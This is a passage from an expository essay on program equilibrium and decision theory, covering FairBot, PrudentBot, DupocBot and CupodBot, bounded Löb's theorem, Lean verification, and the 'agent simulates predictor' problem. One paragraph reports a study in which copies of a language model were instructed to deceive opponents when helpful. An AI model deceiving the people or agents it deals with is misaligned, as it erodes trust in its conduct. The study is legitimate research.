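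*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is "limit computable": a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the oracle's odds, though there may be no way to tell how close any estimate is. The halting problem is also limit computable. One can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but nobody can tell when to trust it. The paper also shows that a reflective oracle is less powerful than the ability to solve the halting problem, because its random answers give too little information.

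The "grain of truth" requirement is that a player who learns from experience should start by giving some probability to what the other players will actually do. This is hard to satisfy when the others are learning about the player in the same way, since each one's list of possible opponents has to include learners as complicated as itself. A reflective oracle makes it possible, because machines that consult the oracle can reason about other machines that do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction from machines that return 0 or 1 to machines with any finite set of outputs, and applies it to games that unfold over several moves. There is still no deadline by which the estimates must become accurate, so a player who has to move by a certain time cannot know whether the current estimate is accurate.

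## Programs that prove things about each other

A program can avoid endless simulation by searching for a proof of what its opponent will do. Once the program finds a proof, its prediction is final, whereas an estimate may still change. Barasz and colleagues showed that such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if different people wrote them in different ways.

### FairBot

The simplest example in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

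```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) = cooperate"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

FairBot can refer to its own text by quining. For now, `provable` looks for proofs of any length, so it needs the imaginary halting device.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof that this opponent cooperates takes only a few lines. It defects against a program that always defects, because PA proves only truths and so cannot prove that this opponent cooperates. For the same reason, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

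With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, anyone who defects against an unexploitable program gets 1, and anyone who cooperates gets at most 3. So if two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

### Two FairBots

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that both should fail to find a proof and defect. When Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two programs of this kind would do, every one either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

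The two programs cooperate. Slepnev proved this first, in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that treats the players as two separate programs, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. If PA proves A, then B is true, because FairBot 2 cooperates when there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
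2. If PA proves B, then A is true, because FairBot 1 follows the same rule.
3. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B.
4. So if PA proves "A and B", then A and B are both true.
5. PA can follow steps 1 to 4, which use only the code of the two programs and basic facts about proofs. So PA proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
7. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

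A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate, just as a proof that the $10 was worthless in the five-and-ten problem made the agent refuse it, which made the statement true. Löb's theorem applies to both cases, whether or not the result is good for anyone. The programs can't be cooperating because it is better for them, since FairBot's code doesn't use payoffs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes some people who had argued that this was the reason.

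### Why there is no regress

FairBot 1 goes through texts one at a time and checks whether each is a valid proof of B. Each check takes a limited number of steps, and its result doesn't depend on how far FairBot 2 has got in its own search. A simulation of FairBot 2 would have to run that search, but a search for proofs doesn't, so neither program needs the other to finish first.

The proof that both FairBots cooperate doesn't go on forever, because it uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. This sentence comes from the proof of Löb's theorem and, in this case, means "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". A few steps of reasoning about it replace an endless chain in which FairBot 1 proves that FairBot 2 proves that FairBot 1 proves something, and so on.

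Löb's theorem doesn't support mutual defection, although that outcome also seems consistent. If both programs defected, it would be false that either cooperates, so both searches for a proof of cooperation would fail and both programs would defect. But to get from "PA proves that both programs defect" to "both programs defect", PA would have to prove that it doesn't also prove that they cooperate. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA cannot do. FairBot cooperates when a proof exists and defects when none does, and only the first of these rules gives an implication that the theorem can be applied to.

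### FairBots that look different

Steps 1 and 2 use only the fact that each program cooperates if PA proves that the other one does. The programs can therefore differ in everything else, including their programming language. If one player writes FairBot in Python and the other writes it in C++, they still cooperate, whereas they would both defect if they did this with `clique`, the program that compares texts.

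Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues require only that there is a common system to which Löb's theorem applies, that each FairBot's system proves everything the common one proves, and that the common system can prove this. For example, one FairBot might use PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent (PA+1), while the other uses PA with the extra axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. The two systems contradict each other, but any proof in PA is valid in both, so the programs cooperate.

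I would not submit the FairBot with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, though, because it can be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates if PA proves that 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. PA proves no such thing, so the opponent always defects. But from its false axiom, this FairBot can derive that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that its opponent cooperates. It then cooperates and gets 0. The two FairBots need a shared core of reasoning to cooperate with each other, but a program is unexploitable only if what it proves about its opponents is true.

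### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it a payoff of 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Earlier, Oesterheld argued that the right choice depends on who wrote the opponent. Barasz and colleagues think cooperating here is a mistake, and compare the program that always cooperates to a cold virus.

Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak there, but viruses very rarely do this. You can assign payoffs that make this a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody thinks you should therefore cooperate in return by going out and spreading it. If a virus could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might have a reason to negotiate with it, but real viruses can't.

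PrudentBot adds a second test to FairBot's. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against `defectbot`, a program that always defects:

```
def prudentbot(opponent):
    if (provable_in_PA("opponent(prudentbot) = cooperate") and
        provable_in_PA_plus_1("opponent(defectbot) = defect")):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

It gets these results:

| Opponent | Opponent's move | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against the same opponent |
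|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 3 |
| Always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The constant cooperator fails the new test because it cooperates even with `defectbot`, and the constant defector fails FairBot's original test. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

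The argument for cooperation with FairBot takes a little more work:

1. PA proves that `defectbot` defects against FairBot. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that `defectbot` cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects.
2. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can follow step 1 and prove that FairBot defects against `defectbot`. FairBot passes the new test.
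3. PA can check the proof in step 2, so it knows that FairBot passes. It can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if FairBot provably cooperates with PrudentBot.
4. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if PrudentBot provably cooperates with it. The two programs are now in the same position as two FairBots, and both cooperate.

PA can't prove step 2 without the extra axiom, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that `defectbot` cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it.

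The same difficulty arises when PrudentBot faces a copy of itself. PrudentBot defects against `defectbot`, but proving this also requires assuming that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, its copy would fail the new test and PrudentBot would defect against it.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs a test involving some third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against a constant cooperator. Suppose a program looks only at what it can prove about its opponent's move against itself, and suppose PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, and the constant cooperator provably cooperates with everyone. The program can prove the same thing about both opponents' moves, so it cooperates with the constant cooperator too.

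### No program is best against everyone

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. These decide only by whether they can prove certain statements about how their opponent acts against them and against simpler programs. Their rules can be written as formulas of provability logic, and two of the group checked the paper's results with a program that works with such formulas. Modal agents respond only to how an opponent behaves, not to how its code is written, so `clique` is not one.

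No modal agent, including PrudentBot, does best against every other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with `defectbot`. PrudentBot defects against `defectbot`, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. The constant cooperator gets 3, because TrollBot cooperates with it.

Another obstacle is that each modal agent can reason only up to a fixed strength. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants, each requiring more axioms than the last to prove that it cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against `defectbot` reaches mutual cooperation with none of the variants beyond some point in the series. A player could submit a program that uses stronger axioms, but it would fail in the same way with variants further along.

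"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" suggests that PrudentBot is good enough against the opponents one should expect to meet, because some programs ignore their opponents' behaviour, others respond to it sensibly, and a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally. This seems reasonable to me, but the paper doesn't formalise it. The argument also depends on who writes the programs, and someone who wants to influence how others write theirs could have a reason to submit a TrollBot.

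### Proofs of limited length

To obtain a program that always halts, one can limit the length of the proofs it considers. Critch studied a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters. In 2022, he, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed it under the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def dupocbot(opponent):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent(dupocbot) = cooperate"):
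        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

There are finitely many texts of at most $k$ characters, so the search always ends, although it would take impossibly long for any useful $k$.

If $k$ is too small, DupocBot finds no proofs and defects even against a program that always cooperates. Finding out how long the proof of mutual cooperation is and then choosing a larger $k$ might not fix this, because $k$ is part of DupocBot's code. Changing it produces a different program and a different statement to prove, so the proof might become longer each time we raise the limit. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows that a proof exists without bounding its length.

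Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and write $\Box_n\,p(k)$ for "$p(k)$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters". Then, for any function $f$ that grows fast enough,

$$\text{if PA proves } \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\rightarrow p(k)\big),\ \text{ then PA proves } p(k) \text{ for all } k \text{ above some threshold.}$$

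(Strictly, the theorem is about a version of PA with numbers written in binary and abbreviations allowed.) How fast $f$ must grow depends on how long a PA proof is needed to verify another proof of a given length. If the length needed grows only in proportion to the length of the proof being verified, $f$ only has to grow faster than the logarithm of $k$.

The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with a limit on the length of each proof. Choose a function $g$ that grows faster than the logarithm of $k$ but much more slowly than $f$. For each $k$, let $L(k)$ be a sentence that means "if $L(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$".

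1. Suppose $L(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters.
2. PA can check that proof. Putting the check together with $L(k)$ gives a proof of $p(k)$. For large $k$ this takes fewer than $f(k)$ characters, because $g$ grows so much more slowly than $f$.
3. By assumption, $p(k)$ is true if it has such a proof. So $p(k)$ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish $L(k)$ for every large $k$ at once, in a single proof of fixed length. To get a proof for one particular $k$, one only has to add a few lines that contain that number.
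5. Writing $k$ in binary takes about $\log_2 k$ digits, so for large $k$ the proof of $L(k)$ has fewer than $g(k)$ characters. By steps 1 to 3, $p(k)$ is true.

For DupocBot, let $p(k)$ be "DupocBot with limit $k$ cooperates with itself", and let $f(k) = k$. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so $p(k)$ is true. The theorem implies that DupocBot cooperates with itself whenever $k$ is large enough.

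Raising the limit makes the proof only slightly longer. If $k$ is $10^{100}$, writing it down takes 333 binary digits, while DupocBot may use $10^{100}$ characters. The theorem shows that the proof fits when $k$ is above some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold's value.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ in both code and limit. Each must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other does, and each gets an extra allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough.

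Critch also thinks the result challenges causal decision theory. Suppose two of these programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time, so neither can affect what the other prints. Someone who holds the other move fixed will say that printing "defect" would have earned 5 instead of 3. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. Getting $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem is impossible in the same way if the predictor is perfect.

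A causal decision theorist can agree with most of this, and she can submit DupocBot for the same reason she could submit `clique`. She disagrees only about what a program should print once both players have submitted their code.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule:

```
def cupodbot(opponent):
    if provable_within(k, "opponent(cupodbot) = defect"):
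        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

Two CupodBots defect against each other when $k$ is large, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot defects against itself, it finds the proof and defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with the two moves exchanged.

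Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, which rules out one of the four outcomes, but the other three seemed possible. Duclaux and colleagues settle the question with an argument about exchanging the two moves everywhere, which they call transposition.

Their proof system is PA with two extra symbols, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". Its only additional axiom says that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. So if someone takes a valid proof and swaps the two symbols throughout, the result is another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot's code, and the reverse. The outcome now follows in a few steps:

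1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot.
2. Swapping the moves turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". CupodBot searches for a proof of exactly that.
3. A proof of one statement becomes a proof of the other, with the same length. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. Suppose both succeed. Then DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot has just proved that CupodBot cooperates, and the system proves only truths. So this is impossible.
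5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. This result holds for every $k$, whereas the results that use Löb's theorem hold only for large $k$.

CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, while DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the limit. Each program therefore makes its default move, and DupocBot wins because it defects while CupodBot cooperates. A program that cooperates by default can be exploited in this way whenever its opponent defects and it cannot prove that.

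The result depends on a proof system that treats the two moves exactly alike. If "cooperate" took one more character to write than "defect", swapping them could lengthen a proof just below the limit enough to put it above. I doubt such a small difference would change the outcome for most values of $k$, but the argument would no longer rule it out. Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their own system.

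### What Lean has checked

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues also wrote theirs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Their library covers 12 programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, the constant programs and several that run their opponents. These form 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. Lean has checked the outcome of 69 pairs, including DupocBot against CupodBot. For the other nine, it has checked what the outcome would be under each possible answer to an open question.

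Language models wrote most of the proofs, which take up about 159,000 lines, but Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it. Lean can't check whether the definitions capture the intended ideas, so a sceptical reader would have to examine ten definitions and trust the logic library they build on.

About 96,000 of the lines prove a limit on how long a proof becomes when the system checks it internally. The 2022 paper had assumed that this length grows in proportion to the original proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are extremely short compared with $k$.

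The work also corrected a mistake in the 2022 paper about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The paper lists DIMCID as cooperating with a constant cooperator. But suppose the system proves that DIMCID defects. Then it also proves "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", since the "if" part is false. DIMCID finds this proof, which is spurious in the same way as the one in the five-and-ten problem, and defects. So DIMCID defects if there is a short enough proof that it defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once $k$ is large enough.

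### What depends on open questions about proof length

The nine undecided pairs all involve a program that would have to prove that another program's search fails. That proof can be longer than any the other program checked. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it defects against itself, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, but no proof of at most $k$ symbols shows that it does.

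In one of the undecided pairs, Duclaux and colleagues match DupocBot against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The program searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this, which requires proving within $k$ symbols that a search with the same limit fails. If DupocBot finds a proof, both cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 5, and its opponent gets 0.

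An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DupocBot is CupodBot, so DupocBot has to rule out a contradiction among the proofs the other program considers. More exactly, if DupocBot finds its proof, the system can prove, in about $k$ symbols, that no proof of up to about $k$ symbols ends in a contradiction. For any fixed number $n$, the system can prove that no proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction by checking them all, but this takes an enormous number of symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of this statement needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols, for some $\varepsilon$ above zero. Nobody knows whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

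This matters for PrudentBot too. If it uses the same limit $k$ for both tests, nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot. In each case, both programs cooperate if a short proof exists and defect if none does. The original PrudentBot avoided this problem by using PA+1 for its new test, but a stronger axiom does not remove the limit on proof length. Giving that test a much higher limit would probably help. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for limited programs "with the right parameters", which may rule out equal limits.

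### Programs that know each other only in part

Few real players can read each other's complete code. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead receives a probability for each of eight possible opponents. It cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.8, a version of DupocBot defects when it receives a 70% probability of facing another DupocBot and a 30% probability of facing a program that always defects.

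*Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes. At 0 the information doesn't narrow down the opponent at all, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. The experiments obscure the opponent's identity in two ways, by making it harder to tell apart either programs that act alike or programs with similar code. They then compute the equilibria and simulate populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

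Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at these levels of transparency:

| Required probability $\alpha$ | Confusing programs that act alike | Confusing programs with similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, nearly all reached mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges populations kept cycling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout.

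The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that DupocBot does not find the disputed proofs, which is still an open question. If it does find them, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but it can also appear at low transparency and disappear at levels in between. The exact numbers also depend on the choice of eight programs.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers cases where each player can always change their program's move without changing the information the other program receives. The only equilibria are then those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Partial information about a program therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do.

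### Language models that write the programs

A language model can read an opponent's code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when random strings replaced all the names in the code. These predictions are much less reliable than a proof, though newer models may do better.

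They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Between stages, each copy saw its opponent's last program and wrote a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and then relied increasingly on past moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat. In an evolutionary simulation based on the average payoffs, a population of honest models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, models that simply maximised their payoff took over.

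We can't conclude much from these results about whether programs would cooperate in a single round because of what they read in each other's code, since tit for tat works in a repeated game even if nobody can see any code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently used language models to read an opponent's program and rewrite their own in response, but they tested this on coordination games. A test closer to FairBot would have models write programs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without showing the models their opponents beforehand.

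## When the agent can compute the prediction before choosing

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when their limit on proof length is high enough. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010, usually called "agent simulates predictor", raising the agent's limit can instead cost it $999,000. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, so it works out the choice from a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent can run the predictor and find out the forecast before it chooses.

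### Two limits on proof length

Slepnev turned the problem into two proof searches. The agent searches PA proofs of at most $M$ characters. The predictor searches proofs of at most $N$ characters, where $N$ is far smaller than $M$, but it uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

```
def predictor():
    if provable_in_PA_plus_1(N, "agent() = 'one box'"):
        return "one box"
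    return "two boxes"

def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = "two boxes", 0
    for action, payoff in payoffs_proved_in_PA(M):
        if payoff > best_payoff:
            best_action, best_payoff = action, payoff
    return best_action
```

Here `payoffs_proved_in_PA(M)` lists every action and payoff for which PA proves, within the limit, "if `agent()` returns this action, then `world()` returns this payoff". The program `world()` fills box B if `predictor()` returns "one box". (Slepnev did not say what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way. In this listing, it leaves the box empty.)

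The predictor can reason as follows:

1. The agent's limit is high enough for a proof that goes through the predictor's whole search step by step. So the agent proves that box B contains some amount $X$, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. The agent then also proves that one-boxing yields $X$ and that two-boxing yields $X$ + $1,000.
3. The agent could still take one box only if it had another proof, showing that one-boxing yields more than $X$ + $1,000.
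4. In that case PA would prove two different payoffs for one-boxing. By going through the agent's run, PA would also prove that the agent one-boxes. So PA would be inconsistent.
5. PA is consistent, by the extra axiom. So the agent takes both boxes.

This argument is short because it doesn't require running the agent or working out $X$. The predictor leaves box B empty. The agent computes the prediction, correctly concludes that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

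An agent with a much lower limit $m$, low enough that a complete record of its run fits into a proof of $N$ characters, cannot go through the predictor's search. But if $m$ still allows a little reasoning, the agent can prove that if it returns "one box", the record of its run is a proof that it does, and the predictor will find that proof. One-boxing therefore yields $1,000,000.

The weaker agent finds no proof that any action pays more than $1,000,000. If it found one, it would take that action and receive $1,001,000, because PA proves only truths. It would then have taken both boxes even though the predictor had proved that it would take one, which is impossible because PA+1 also proves only truths. It therefore takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

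| Agent's limit | Can it derive the forecast? | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$, far below $N$ | No | One box | $1,000,000 |
| $M$, far above $N$ | Yes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The gaps between the limits have to be enormous, because a record of a search has to cover every text the search examines. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 characters.

### A deduction is not an observation

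An outside observer can see that the forecast depends on how the agent decides, and would draw an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast. An FDT agent given this graph would set its output to "one box", change the forecast to match, and take one box. But an agent that has to find the dependence by itself has already proved that the forecast is "two boxes", so it gives that forecast a probability of 1, and conditioning on either choice doesn't change this. It then compares the two actions with the contents of the box held fixed, as a CDT agent does.

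TDT and FDT need the agent either to be uncertain about the prediction when it chooses or to ignore what it knows. Similarly, the extra node in Yudkowsky's calculator example was useful only to someone who hadn't done the multiplication.

A TDT agent conditions on what it knows, which now includes the forecast. An updateless agent does not condition on its observations, but it deduces the forecast from source code it could read from the start, so the forecast isn't an observation. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski describes FDT as a framework that may or may not be updateless, and says that the version that updates is basically TDT. Neither version has a rule for ignoring something the agent has deduced.

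The stronger agent is arguably right to take both boxes. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Whatever the agent does, an inconsistent predictor could "prove" that it one-boxes, and then two-boxing would be best. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". One might have expected it to prove both or neither.

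Adding an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent doesn't help. If two such systems each prove the other consistent, each also proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both are inconsistent. Either the agent or the predictor must therefore have weaker axioms, and the outcome depends on which one does.

### Stronger axioms and stronger oracles

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two arrangements of Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that every theorem of PA is true.

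| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited proof length | PA, unlimited proof length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited proof length | ZFC, limited proof length | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first arrangement, the agent can't go through the predictor's search, but it can prove that the search will reach the right answer, so it treats the forecast as matching its choice. In the second, the agent learns the forecast and then treats it as fixed. Both agents implicitly follow the rule of playing chicken with the universe, because they search for the best payoff first, so the rule does not prevent the loss.

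A more powerful device does not prevent two-boxing either. A hypothetical second-level device would answer halting questions about programs that can use an ordinary halting device. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives one player the second-level device and the other an ordinary one with stronger axioms. The agent one-boxes if the predictor has the second-level device, and two-boxes if it has that device itself. These agents have no rule for when to stop reasoning, and they use everything they can learn from their device.

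A halting oracle does help against a predictor that runs the agent for $N$ steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. The agent leaves the hard computation to the oracle, which answers immediately, so the agent finishes in a few steps. If the predictor can consult the oracle too, it can follow those steps, and the agent proves that the prediction will match its choice.

Without a device, the agent has to search for this proof itself and finish within $N$ steps. Suppose $N$ has 1,000 random binary digits. Any proof about the predictor has to quote $N$, so it is at least 1,000 binary digits long. There are $2^{1000}$ texts of that length, which is more than $N$, so an exhaustive search takes too long.

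The search can succeed if $N$ is huge but easy to write down, such as $10^{10^{10^{1000}}}$. The agent then needs to track its own running time, since its payoff depends on both what it returns and when. It stops as soon as it proves that returning "one box" now will earn the million. This works only when the proof is short enough to find before the deadline.

### Ignoring some deductions

An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it chooses as it would have before it learnt how the coin landed. An agent could treat deductions the same way, computing the prediction but choosing as though it hadn't.

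Demski tests this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact that is hard to compute. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a distant digit of pi is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. Before the agent computes the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. An agent that ignores its observations but not the results of its computations will still refuse once it has computed that the digit is odd.

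It is hard to say which deductions the agent should ignore. If it ignored them all, it would not know what its actions do. If it ignored everything about the predictor, it would treat a predictor that always fills box B just like one that reasons about the agent, and would give up $1,000 for no benefit. The agent has to read the predictor's code to tell the two apart, but reading the code may also reveal the forecast.

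In a comment under Demski's essay, Stuart Armstrong suggests that the agent look for problems of this kind at the beginning and commit itself as soon as it detects one. Demski replies that the agent's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such problems or decide what to do about them. He also doubts that one can sort information into what to use and what to ignore. A more general question is how one's action should respond to each piece of information.

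Wei Dai had tried another way of settling this early in 2011. In his theory UDT2, the agent chooses which program to turn into. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, it could become a program that takes one box without running the predictor. He thought UDT2 solved the problem but did not explain how, and in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* he says he is not very happy with it. According to Demski, UDT2 is totally updateless, but nobody has defined it precisely. It therefore provides no testable stopping rule.

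### Choosing a policy after a little reasoning

Demski's own proposal makes the agent think in two stages. It uses logical induction. Let $P_n$ be the probabilities that this method assigns after $n$ stages, and let $f(n)$ be a much earlier stage. A policy is a program that takes $P_n$ as input and returns an action. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the logical induction up to stage $f(n)$.
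2. It uses those early probabilities to estimate the payoff of each policy, and selects the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi)$, where $U$ is its utility.
3. It continues up to stage $n$ and does what $\pi$ says to do, given $P_n$.

Later deductions can therefore affect the action, but only as the policy allows. The agent also sometimes tries out policies in a way that it can't predict from its early probabilities, so that a bad first estimate doesn't make it reject a good policy forever.

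For example, suppose the agent selects its policy at stage 100, the predictor makes its forecast at stage 10,000, and the agent acts at stage 1,000,000. By stage 10,000, the predictor can work out which policy the agent selected. At stage 100, the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it can expect the forecast to match its policy. A policy of one-boxing whatever it later deduces has an expected payoff of about $1,000,000, and a policy of two-boxing about $1,000. The agent selects one-boxing, and the box is full. By stage 1,000,000, the agent can deduce that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

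Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The best policy is then to one-box just over 95% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability, the best policy is to always one-box.

An agent using the same method gets the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, refuses to pay when it gets the letter about termites, and pays in counterfactual mugging if the digit is still unknown at stage $f(n)$. All these results are asymptotic, so they hold once $n is large enough, but they don't specify how large $n$ must be.

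The method depends on the choice of $f$. If $f(n)$ is too late, the agent already knows the forecast when it selects its policy. If it is too early, the agent's probabilities and policy are close to nonsense. A function that grows more slowly covers more problems, but the agent takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski has no principled way of choosing $f$ and calls policy selection a "dirty trick".

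Commenters have not found a way to choose the stage either. Richard Ngo suggests using an even earlier stage, $f(f(n))$, to decide how to use stage $f(n)$. Martín Soto answers that extra levels protect the agent better from harmful knowledge but also lead the earliest selector to make more silly decisions. He thinks no general solution exists, because "too early" just means that the agent has taken in too little information, and "too late" that it has taken in too much. The right balance depends on which problems the agent will face.

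Suppose someone builds an agent, examines its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. If the agent selects its policy before it knows that it exists, it plants flowers. But its starting axioms may already include a description of itself, or its first sense data may show that it exists. In either case, there is no stage at which it can select a policy without knowing that it exists.

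According to Demski, Troll Bridge also defeats policy selection for every $f$ that keeps growing, however slowly, because the agent eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad before it selects its policy. Paul Christiano doubts this argument. He recommends checking what happens when one of the imaginary traders whose bets set the probabilities controls 90% of the money and wants to cross. Demski expects that trader to be ruined as soon as the proof appears, but agrees that someone should check this more thoroughly.

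The same approach is unlikely to work with proofs, where the agent would use a short search to decide whether a longer one is worthwhile. The agent would have to conclude that if it stops now, the predictor can prove that it one-boxes, and that if it continues, it will get at most $1,000. The first claim holds only if the agent stops early enough, but by then it must also have verified that the predictor's limited search reaches no false conclusions. The bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. Logical induction has an advantage here because it can come to trust a stronger proof system from that system's record, without proving it consistent.

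### Learning from repeated encounters

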